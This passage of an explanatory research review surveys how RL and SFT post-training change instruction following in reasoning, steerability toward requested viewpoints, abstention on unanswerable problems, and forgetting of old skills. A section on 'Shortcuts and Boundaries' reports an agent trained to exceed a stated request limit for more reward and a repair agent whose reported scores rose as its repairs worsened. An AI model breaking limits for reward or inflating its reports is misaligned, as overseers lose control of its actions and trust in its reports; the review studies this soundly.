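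When Kwon and colleagues told a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and let it try again, compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of this gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made word limits easier to meet. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that they had rewritten to comply. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

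### Correcting only the first mistake

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, got much further with smaller corrections. On ReasonIF, their two starting models, Qwen3-32B and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, complied 13% and 8% of the time. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a response, and an editor (a program, GPT-5 or both) finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction.
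2. The editor replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation, up to ten times.
4. Training raises the probability of the replacement tokens only. A KL penalty keeps the rest of the model's writing close to the original.

Suppose the prompt asks for reasoning in Chinese and the model starts in English. The editor replaces the opening with a Chinese token and lets the model continue. Training minimizes −log π(y*|s), where s is the text up to the mistake and y* is the replacement. This is the SFT loss, computed on a few tokens instead of the whole response.

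The table compares this with other ways to train Qwen3-32B. The new instructions, such as to compare two approaches before choosing one, had a different structure from those in training. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad problems with no instruction about the reasoning.

| Training | ReasonIF | New instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on the full edited responses | 40% | 5% | 61% |
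| SFT on GPT-5's full responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits collected once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits collected throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Training the model to imitate GPT-5 improved compliance but lowered its maths score by 18 points, another case of supervised fine-tuning on another model's text damaging an unrelated skill. Training on edits gave similar or better compliance and lowered the maths score by two to four points. Collecting new edits throughout training gave the highest compliance with the six practised instructions, but a fixed set of edits generalised better to new instructions.

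GRPO had trouble teaching behaviour that the models never showed beforehand. Neither model reasoned in JSON before training, and compliance with that instruction was still 0% afterwards. Qwen3-32B also never reasoned in capital letters at first, and its compliance after training averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Edits avoid this problem by supplying the missing behaviour. With them, the model learned it within about 850 training steps, so its earlier reasoning training had not made it unable to change.

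Yakovleva and colleagues also used edits to teach Qwen3-32B to draft an answer, check it against the instruction and revise it. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for the kinds of constraint used in training and went from 93% to 91% for the others. The checking step was the weak point, as the model noticed and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke an instruction.

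### Rewarding compliance directly

Ordinary RL works well for instructions about the answer, because reasoning models already follow them often enough to provide examples to reinforce. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used RL this way without help from a stronger model. Programs checked the constraints that have clear rules. For constraints such as imitating an author's style, they trained a reward model on responses from the model being trained. To label these responses, they added constraints to a prompt one at a time. They treated the response written with the latest constraint as a good example of following it, and the response written just before it was added as a bad one.

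Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on several rewards, mixing maths and science problems with instruction-following tasks. Its IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average on six reasoning benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Within that average, its AIME 2025 score fell slightly, from 38.7% to 36.0%, and gains on other benchmarks made up the difference.

Training on instructions alone can also leave reasoning intact. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that RL on instruction following raised Command R7B's score on MATH-500 by 2.0 to 2.6 points, although the training included no maths. *VerIF* (2025) found no general loss and some gain on GSM8K. But Wei and colleagues found that their two base models began to answer maths problems directly instead of working through them, and solved fewer. The starting model may explain the difference, since base models probably lose the habit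 of reasoning step by step more easily.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones can do far better. In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported 83.13% on IFBench, the best result at the time, after a stage of RL on instruction following. NVIDIA put that stage first because it could make responses less appealing to human judges. Later RLHF repaired this and had a negligible effect on instruction following.

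## Can training toward one viewpoint make a model unable to adopt another on request?

Training a model toward one viewpoint makes answers from the opposite viewpoint less likely, so a request for that viewpoint is harder for the model to follow than a request about format. For example, a user might ask a model trained to favour careful planning to argue for spontaneity. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a disagreement and checked at intervals whether they could still take the other.

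### The experiment

The questions come from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each combination of model and training setting had twelve runs, one toward each end of each dimension. Each run used only about 220 to 250 questions, with every question shown in both answer orders and the whole set repeated three times. All questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, were reserved for testing.

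One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Suppose a run trains the model to choose the detailed plan, and similar answers to similar questions. Dierking and colleagues then used three kinds of prompt:

- The *neutral* prompt asks which option the model would normally choose.
- The *steering* prompt states a principle, such as being comfortable with ambiguity, and tells the model to follow it even against its own preference.
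- The *recognition* prompt states the same principle but asks only which option fits it better.

The model answers A or B, and each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter, averaged over both orders of the options. Suppose the prompt asks for flexibility, and the open itinerary gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. Its average is 0.45, against 0.55 for the detailed plan, so steering has failed. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both the principle favoring flexibility and the one favoring planning. A model that always picks the detailed plan therefore scores 0%, not 50%. Recognition is scored the same way.

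### The default moves, then steering fails

Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of unseen questions and recognized both matching answers on 76%. After SFT, it chose the trained side by default on all of them, while steerability fell to 0.9% and recognition to 11%. Results were almost the same for questions about work and family, although the model had trained on neither topic. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 updates, each on a single question.

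All the training prompts were neutral, so the objective did not require the model to ignore steering prompts. The model must have become less responsive to them because training changed weights that all prompts share.

The results for DPO on GPT-4.1 mini are more encouraging, because they show that a model can develop a one-sided default and still take the other side on request. DPO has its own β, and a higher value holds the model closer to the reference during training. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of this coefficient, so the values here are converted.) The default collapsed almost completely to one side at both β = 0.05 and β = 2, but steerability fell below 25% at β = 0.05 and stayed above 80% at β = 2.

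For RLHF, they trained reward models on the same preferences and then optimized Llama-3.1 against them. The final models gave these results on the neutral prompt:

| β | Chooses the trained side | Probability on the letters A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% |

The shift between β = 0.2 and β = 0.02 is about what the theory predicts. The typical reward gap between the two answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 across runs. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by about 3 million at β = 0.02. A factor of 4.5 is often too small to overturn the base model's preference. Steerability and recognition fell during training at every β, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker.

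In the five dimensions where the base model had a clear initial preference, steerability also fell faster in the SFT runs that trained against that preference.

Training amplified small majorities here too. When Dierking and colleagues flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% of training questions, the reward models still favored the majority view on most questions. At β = 0.001, the default was about as one-sided with 25% of labels flipped (93%) as with unanimous labels (92%), and it was 70% with 45% flipped.

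I would not read the RLHF runs as a test of ordinary RL, though.

 

The RLHF runs differ from standard RLHF in two ways. First, the training computed the average reward exactly over the two answers instead of sampling responses from the model, so these runs lack any protection that a model gets from learning on its own responses. Second, the KL penalty covered only the balance between the two answers, so it didn't stop the model from drifting in other ways. The base model put 91–95% of its probability on the two answer letters, but most RLHF runs ended below 40%, and comparing two unlikely letters gives only weak evidence about what the model would write. The SFT result is more reliable, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs that kept at least 80% on the letters.

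### Free-form answers hold out longer

Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and let the models explain their view in a few sentences. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7. In the table below, 7 is entirely the trained side, 4 is balanced and 1 is entirely the other side:

| Llama-3.1 with SFT | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for the other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
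| Before training | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| After 1,314 updates | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| End of training | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

After 1,314 updates, steerability was 0.7% on the multiple-choice test. In free-form writing, the same models still leaned toward the other side when the prompt asked for it. The instruction moved their answers further than before, partly because they started further from the requested side (an untrained model at 4.0 can move by at most 3 points). But their final answers supported that side less strongly than before, so someone who asks for the case for spontaneity now gets a lukewarm one. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of its free-form steerability until late in SFT.

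A weaker KL penalty (smaller β) reduced steerability more in the multiple-choice tests, but not in free-form answers. After RLHF, the default moved further toward the trained side when β was smaller, but the loss of steerability depended on the length of training instead. On a scale where 7 is full compliance, averaged over both sides, the base model scored 6.28. The run with β = 0.1 ended at 4.31 and the run with β = 0.001 at 5.38, so the run with the stronger penalty lost more steerability. This comparison is rough because around a third of the free-form answers in both runs were malformed.

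### "Can't" and "won't"

A model can fail to follow a steering prompt because it cannot tell which answer fits the principle, or because it can tell but still gives its usual answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition prompt to separate them. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so by this test only a small share of the failures were "won't" failures.

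They then took the Llama-3.1 models that SFT had made unsteerable and trained them only on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a small number of updates, and by the end of training they were at 94% and 95%. The model still chose its trained side by default on 90% of questions. This default persisted in most runs, but it fell to 35% in the run toward short-term orientation.

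Free-form steerability also recovered, to 6.63 for both sides, slightly above the base model's score. That average covers only valid answers, and one run produced valid answers just 21% of the time.

The recovery doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the steering failures. The two prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may transfer to the other, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. The base model could also steer on more questions than it recognized, which would be odd if steering required recognition.

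The link looks even weaker in their second dataset. It consists of Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, hold opposite majority views. On the political questions, SFT toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%.

The "can't" failures could also have a simpler explanation. In the trip example, the correct reply to one of the two recognition prompts is the open itinerary, which the model has been trained not to choose. A model with a strong habit of picking the detailed plan would fail that question even if it had kept all the information it needs.

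### Erased, or out of reach?

The models could still argue for the other viewpoint in free-form answers, so training is unlikely to have erased it. They also recovered quickly, even on topics outside the training set, which suggests that they had mostly lost access to the viewpoint rather than the viewpoint itself. But recognition training teaches both sides directly, and the models ended up better at both tests than they were at the start, so some of the recovery was probably new learning. Giving the same training to the untrained model would help show how much.

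Research on forgetting has found a similar gap between what models do and what they know. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that when models get worse at old tasks, the cause is often a disrupted link between the task and the model's knowledge, not a loss of that knowledge.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) could measure both because they used an artificial grammar whose rules they knew. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in the text they generated. But when those rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still interpreted them correctly and predicted what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more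 training.

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η. The time until the behaviour disappears is proportional to 1/η, while the time until the internal representation fades is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

The grammar result is consistent with the value experiments, even though recognition collapsed along with steering there, if one-sided training mainly suppressed a kind of answer. Unlike the grammar test, the recognition prompt requires the model to output the suppressed material.

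A possible mechanism comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw A again, and later eroded slowly. In their simplified model, the internal state h of an old fact changes at the rate

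dh/dt ≈ −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

where α measures how much structure all the facts share. If the new answers all lie in one region, their error signals agree and push every old fact the same way. This hides the facts of A but keeps the differences between them. If the new answers come from both regions, the signals largely cancel and only gradual forgetting remains.

One-sided value training resembles the first case, since every rewarded answer lies on the same side. Such a common shift could explain why 48 updates did so much damage and why the damage was easy to undo. This explanation is speculative because Palit and colleagues studied facts, not viewpoints. Both studies of forgetting also found slower, more lasting losses after long training, so a model that recovers quickly from a short run may not recover quickly from a much longer one.

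### Do ordinary chat models have the same problem?

Training a model on 250 questions that all point the same way is unusual. To test the effect of normal post-training, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper defines *in-context steerability* more broadly, as the ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior expectations. For example, the model has to predict a person's next survey answer from several of their previous ones.

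Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The losses in the first set therefore do not reflect a general inability to learn from examples.

The losses in accuracy can be small, however. When Gemma predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The average negative log-probability of the correct answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so its typical probability fell from 22% to less than 2%. Gemma's best guesses were about as good as before, but the model had become far too confident in them.

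These comparisons use finished models, so they can't separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RL. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked models during instruction tuning on general-purpose data in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. When the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned earlier, the model relied on the prompt more at first, then less as tuning continued. Even data without a deliberate slant can make a model less responsive to context, at least on factual matters.

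Released models still respond to many requests for a viewpoint. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one politically loaded term with another reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved toward a user's stated ideology. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), instructions to favour individual rights or government authority shifted answers strongly. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default support for limiting rights and was the easiest model to steer. Across the models tested, how easily a model could be steered did not appear to correlate with its default position.

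Some of a model's ability to adopt a viewpoint on request comes from pre-training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Base already expressed a value most strongly when given a persona that supported it and least when given one that opposed it.

Models are harder to steer toward values that developers usually train against. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), telling models to strongly reject benevolence or concern for others' welfare barely changed their answers. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well models stayed in character when playing 800 fictional characters. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. We would expect these results if safety training reduced steerability. But neither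 study compares a model before and after such training, and villains may be harder to write convincingly even without it.

### Training that keeps other viewpoints available

Sorensen and colleagues propose a different kind of fine-tuning, also called Spectrum Tuning. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers, in random order. Only the outputs count toward the loss. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the ones it has already seen.

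The table shows averages over the three model families. The loss is for multiple-choice tasks that were not in the training data, relative to Spectrum Tuning from a base model. The last column counts distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contained only a description:

| Model | Relative loss | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 11.7 |
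| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 33.4 |

The last row matters most here because it shows that ordinary post-training had not permanently removed the ability to adapt. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests, and they often missed precise requirements, such as answering in five words.

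Dierking and colleagues try to prevent default collapse during RL itself. The developer chooses a target q for how often each viewpoint should appear, and training adds a second penalty for missing it:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the actual mix of viewpoints in the model's responses, and γ is the weight of the new penalty. If p₀ is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce at its optimum, the new optimum for each viewpoint s is

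p*(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(β/(β+γ)) · q(s)^(γ/(β+γ))

If ordinary RLHF would produce one viewpoint 99% of the time and the target is an even split, setting γ equal to β reduces that viewpoint's share to 91%, and setting γ to nine times β reduces it to 61%.

They prove that the new penalty changes only the mix of viewpoints. The reward still determines which arguments the model prefers within each viewpoint. For example, if two arguments for an open itinerary have probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2% under ordinary RLHF, and the penalty raises that viewpoint from 1% to 50%, the arguments rise to 40% and 10%.

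The second penalty also keeps a less rewarded viewpoint from vanishing as β approaches zero, if γ is large enough. If the target is split evenly between two viewpoints and their best responses differ in reward by 0.1, the odds in favor of the more rewarded viewpoint approach 1.1 to 1 when γ is 1, and 22,000 to 1 when γ is 0.01.

The practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, uses one language model to select the relevant prompts and another to rate each response from 1 to 7. It then compares recent ratings, pooled across prompts, with the target. A model could therefore meet the target by taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, without varying its answer to any single question.

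Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs, each with a reward on one dimension and a target on another. In the first, the probability of the rewarded answer on achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence on individualism fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the reward pulled many of the same answers in another direction. Both runs measured the default mix of viewpoints, so we don't know whether the method also preserves the model's ability to adopt a viewpoint on request.

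## Which qualities outside the reward get worse, and which survive?

Training a model to favour planning works directly against spontaneity. A reward for correct maths answers has a looser connection to most other things that people want, and its effect on them depends largely on what that connection is. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a formula for it. They apply it to safety, but it works for any quality s that a grader can score in each response. For a single prompt, the optimal policy under a KL penalty changes the average of s by

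Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(r/β)

Here r is the reward, and the covariance and the average E both run over the reference model's responses. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, the formula reduces to a simple rule: the quality becomes as common in all responses as it used to be in correct ones. Some invented figures, for a reference model that is right half the time:

| Quality | In correct responses | In wrong responses | Overall, before | Overall, at the optimum |
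|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it doesn't know | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Is polite | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Checks its work | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The reward penalizes the first quality, does not depend on the second and promotes the third. The rule covers only prompts in the training set and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Experiments are needed to determine whether a polite model stays polite on other prompts.

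### Why admitting ignorance never pays

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They trained for 200 steps with β = 0.001 using PPO, an older RL algorithm in which a second network predicts the expected reward. They also added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

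On a problem that has an answer, the reward was the usual 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, so any guess with a chance of being right earned more reward on average than "I don't know". Even a tiny chance matters when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to guess or abstain on a hard problem, and 1% of its guesses are right. If training can change only how often it guesses, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 guesses e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as it abstains.

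Models trained in the ordinary runs abstained between 0% and 16% of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems written by people, competition problems with something missing or contradictory, and factual questions such as where all the aliens are. The reward didn't strictly require them to attempt such questions. Every training problem was supposed to have an answer, so a model that said "I don't know" only to impossible problems would have lost no reward.

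The models were already fairly poor at refusing before training, with average refusal rates between 0% and about 20%. RL removed most of that behavior, even though the prompt explicitly asked for refusals. The clearest single drop was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the word problems, from 30% to 8%.

### Adding problems that have no answer

The remedy was to change the data. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems so that they no longer had an answer, for instance by deleting the length of a race from a question about donations per kilometre. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on them. Each cell below compares ordinary RL with RL on the mixed data:

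| Model | Refuses word problems | Refuses competition problems | Refuses factual questions | Accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

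Three models now refused 70–99% of the unanswerable questions, but their average accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest drops, 7 to 10 points for the Qwen models, were on AMC23, which has only 40 competition problems.

Maximizing the new reward means losing some accuracy. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p its chance of solving the problem if it has an answer. Abstaining earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q) · p. If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, q is 0.1, and abstaining earns more on any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. The labels were also imperfect, since two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and accepted only 87%. Training therefore sometimes rewarded the model for abstaining on a problem it could have solved.

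The smallest model could learn to abstain, but it needed more unanswerable problems. When they made up 30% of the training mix, it refused about 90% of the time and its accuracy barely changed. It probably needed more because it abstained too rarely at first for RL to reinforce the behavior. Each step used 1,024 prompts with one response each, so in the 10% mix about 102 prompts were unanswerable. If the model abstains on one in a thousand of these, only about one step in ten contains an example to reinforce. A 50% share was too much for the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama both ended about ten points less accurate than with no unanswerable problems.

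I'd trust the maths results more than the factual ones.

The maths benchmarks include solvable problems, which a model that always abstained would fail. The factual test has only unanswerable questions, so a model that says "I don't know" to every factual question would get full marks.

### When breaking a rule earns more

A reward can also oppose a rule stated in the prompt. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built such tasks for agents, models that act through software tools. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limit how many requests it may send. Nothing blocks requests beyond the limit, and the reward counts the extra real work they produce. The agent can always finish the job within the limit, but earning the highest reward requires exceeding it.

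Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where the model could sometimes get more reward by breaking a limit. Only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, but after 128 updates the model broke the limit to get more reward in 97.9% of attempts. It also did more useful work, so it would have looked like a better agent to someone who watched only output. In another task, the model repaired software and reported on the result, and the reward depended on the report. Reported scores approached the maximum while the repairs got worse.

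Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for any violation changes which strategy is best, provided that

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one)

If the best shortcut earns 0.9 and the best permitted strategy earns 0.6, the penalty λ must exceed 0.3 to make the permitted strategy score higher. Shen used λ = 1. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed partway through, a model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on task reward alone. Both models completed all of the work. The model trained with the penalty also adjusted when the prompt granted wider permission, so it had learned to respond to the limit and not just to avoid the service.

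### Skills that the reward doesn't touch

There is no obvious reason why rewarding a model for correct maths answers should make it worse at coding or common sense. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used RL and SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts with example answers, which for maths came from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and tests of general knowledge and coding.

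Longer or more aggressive training usually produces both more learning and more forgetting, so comparing one RL model with one SFT model would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and scores on old benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores stayed nearly unchanged under RL but fell under SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses on the old benchmarks.

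How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved on the new task, measured by

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π₀

where π₀ is the model before training. (The KL penalty uses the same two distributions in the opposite order.) Shenfeld and colleagues call this relationship an *empirical forgetting law*. A quadratic curve based on this one number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71).

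They examined the law more closely in a small image network, where it accounted for 96%. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network puts 80% of its probability on even labels, including 10% on "0". RL can become fully accurate by dropping the odd labels and scaling up the rest, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, measured in the same direction as the KL penalty. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" needs a divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.3, to reach the same accuracy.

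Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34–58% of the forgetting in this network. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were the correct ones closest to the network's own predictions. SFT on data from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. The damage to instruction following in the earlier imitation experiments may therefore have come more from the distance between teacher and student than from imitation itself. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. Examples from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is more closely related to the teacher. The Qwen model trained on these examples even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside the training domain.

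### Why RL stays closer to its starting point

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might matter: it trains the model on its own responses, and it makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that only reinforced correct responses preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The model therefore keeps its old skills because it learns from its own responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and found that the KL penalty was not the main reason RL preserved old skills.

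Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, RL converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. That policy is the filtered model, if the network can represent it. The proof assumes that each update moves the policy almost all the way to the best fit to its current correct answers. Real updates are small steps, which in Sinha and colleagues' equation favour whichever answer is already more likely, so the theorem doesn't contradict the runs in which RL settled on one of two equally good answers. RL can therefore narrow a model's choice among correct answers and still disturb its other skills less than SFT does.

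*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model with two clusters of behaviour, one old and one new. In this model, the optimum for SFT on new data alone gives the old cluster no weight. RL with a KL penalty disturbs the old cluster only where the two overlap, so the effect is very small if they are far apart. The RL result assumes a training target that explicitly keeps the old behaviour, and a reward for maths alone doesn't provide one for other tasks.

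### Harder tests of the forgetting law

Later experiments give the law mixed support. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six models, so neither result is strong. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct exception: an RL-trained model kept more of its old skill than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. RL does seem to cause less forgetting than SFT, but KL divergence alone probably doesn't explain why in every case.

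Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, made the test harder. They argue that earlier studies used old datasets, which models may have met in pre-training, or a narrow range of tasks. They chose five recent tasks on which Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text, did poorly, and trained it on one after another. The tasks covered medical questions, navigation, visual maths, puzzles and financial charts. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO:

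| Training | Accuracy on each task just after learning it | Accuracy on the same tasks at the end | Eleven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

RL again caused less forgetting than SFT, but it still caused some. After GRPO, the model scored 11 points lower on the tasks it had learned and 6 points lower on general benchmarks. The two studies are compatible if learning unfamiliar tasks in sequence changes the model more than learning a single familiar one.

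A KL penalty gave no reliable protection. It slightly reduced how much the models learned, and it did not consistently improve their final accuracy across three model sizes. The penalty applies to prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on what the model now does with prompts from old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

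B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on the old task's responses. The square root makes this a loose guarantee. With B = 1 and H = 500, a divergence of only 0.0001 per token still allows a loss of 16 percentage points.

Forgetting can even happen within the training task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL and found that models lost some that they had previously solved on every attempt, while rising average accuracy hid the losses. This fits how GRPO works, because a problem that the model always solves produces no update of its own to counteract changes caused by other problems. The paper proposes using a small share of rollouts to revisit such problems.

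### When an omitted quality has to fall

These experiments don't rule out a reward that ignores a quality without harming it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which predates reasoning models, proves a theorem that gives conditions under which this is impossible. In the theorem's setup, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint limits how high the attributes can be together. An optimizer maximizes a *proxy* under this constraint, where the proxy is a score that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest.

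If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The loss of utility depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which loosely means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility down to or below any chosen level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails.

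For example, let two units of effort go into a response's accuracy and clarity, and let each be worth the logarithm of the effort spent on it. The proxy measures accuracy alone:

| Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | Accuracy (the proxy) | Utility (accuracy plus clarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.7 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.9 |

The last step gains 0.05 on the proxy and costs 2.2 in utility.

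The theorem's assumption of a shared constraint is doubtful for a language model. Explanation and calculation compete for space when a response has a strict length limit, but avoiding commas hardly interferes with solving an equation. On MathIF, one model's compliance stayed level while RL raised its accuracy. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language is an intermediate case, since it slightly reduced performance. The theorem also describes an optimizer that reaches the maximum. A KL penalty or an early end to training stops it sooner, and in one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, utility rises at first and falls only later.

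Two changes can provably help. The first is to require the optimizer to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Then, if the proxy reflects how the person values the remaining attributes, any gain on the proxy is also a gain for the person. RL that leaves unrelated skills unchanged comes close to this without anyone specifying those skills. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

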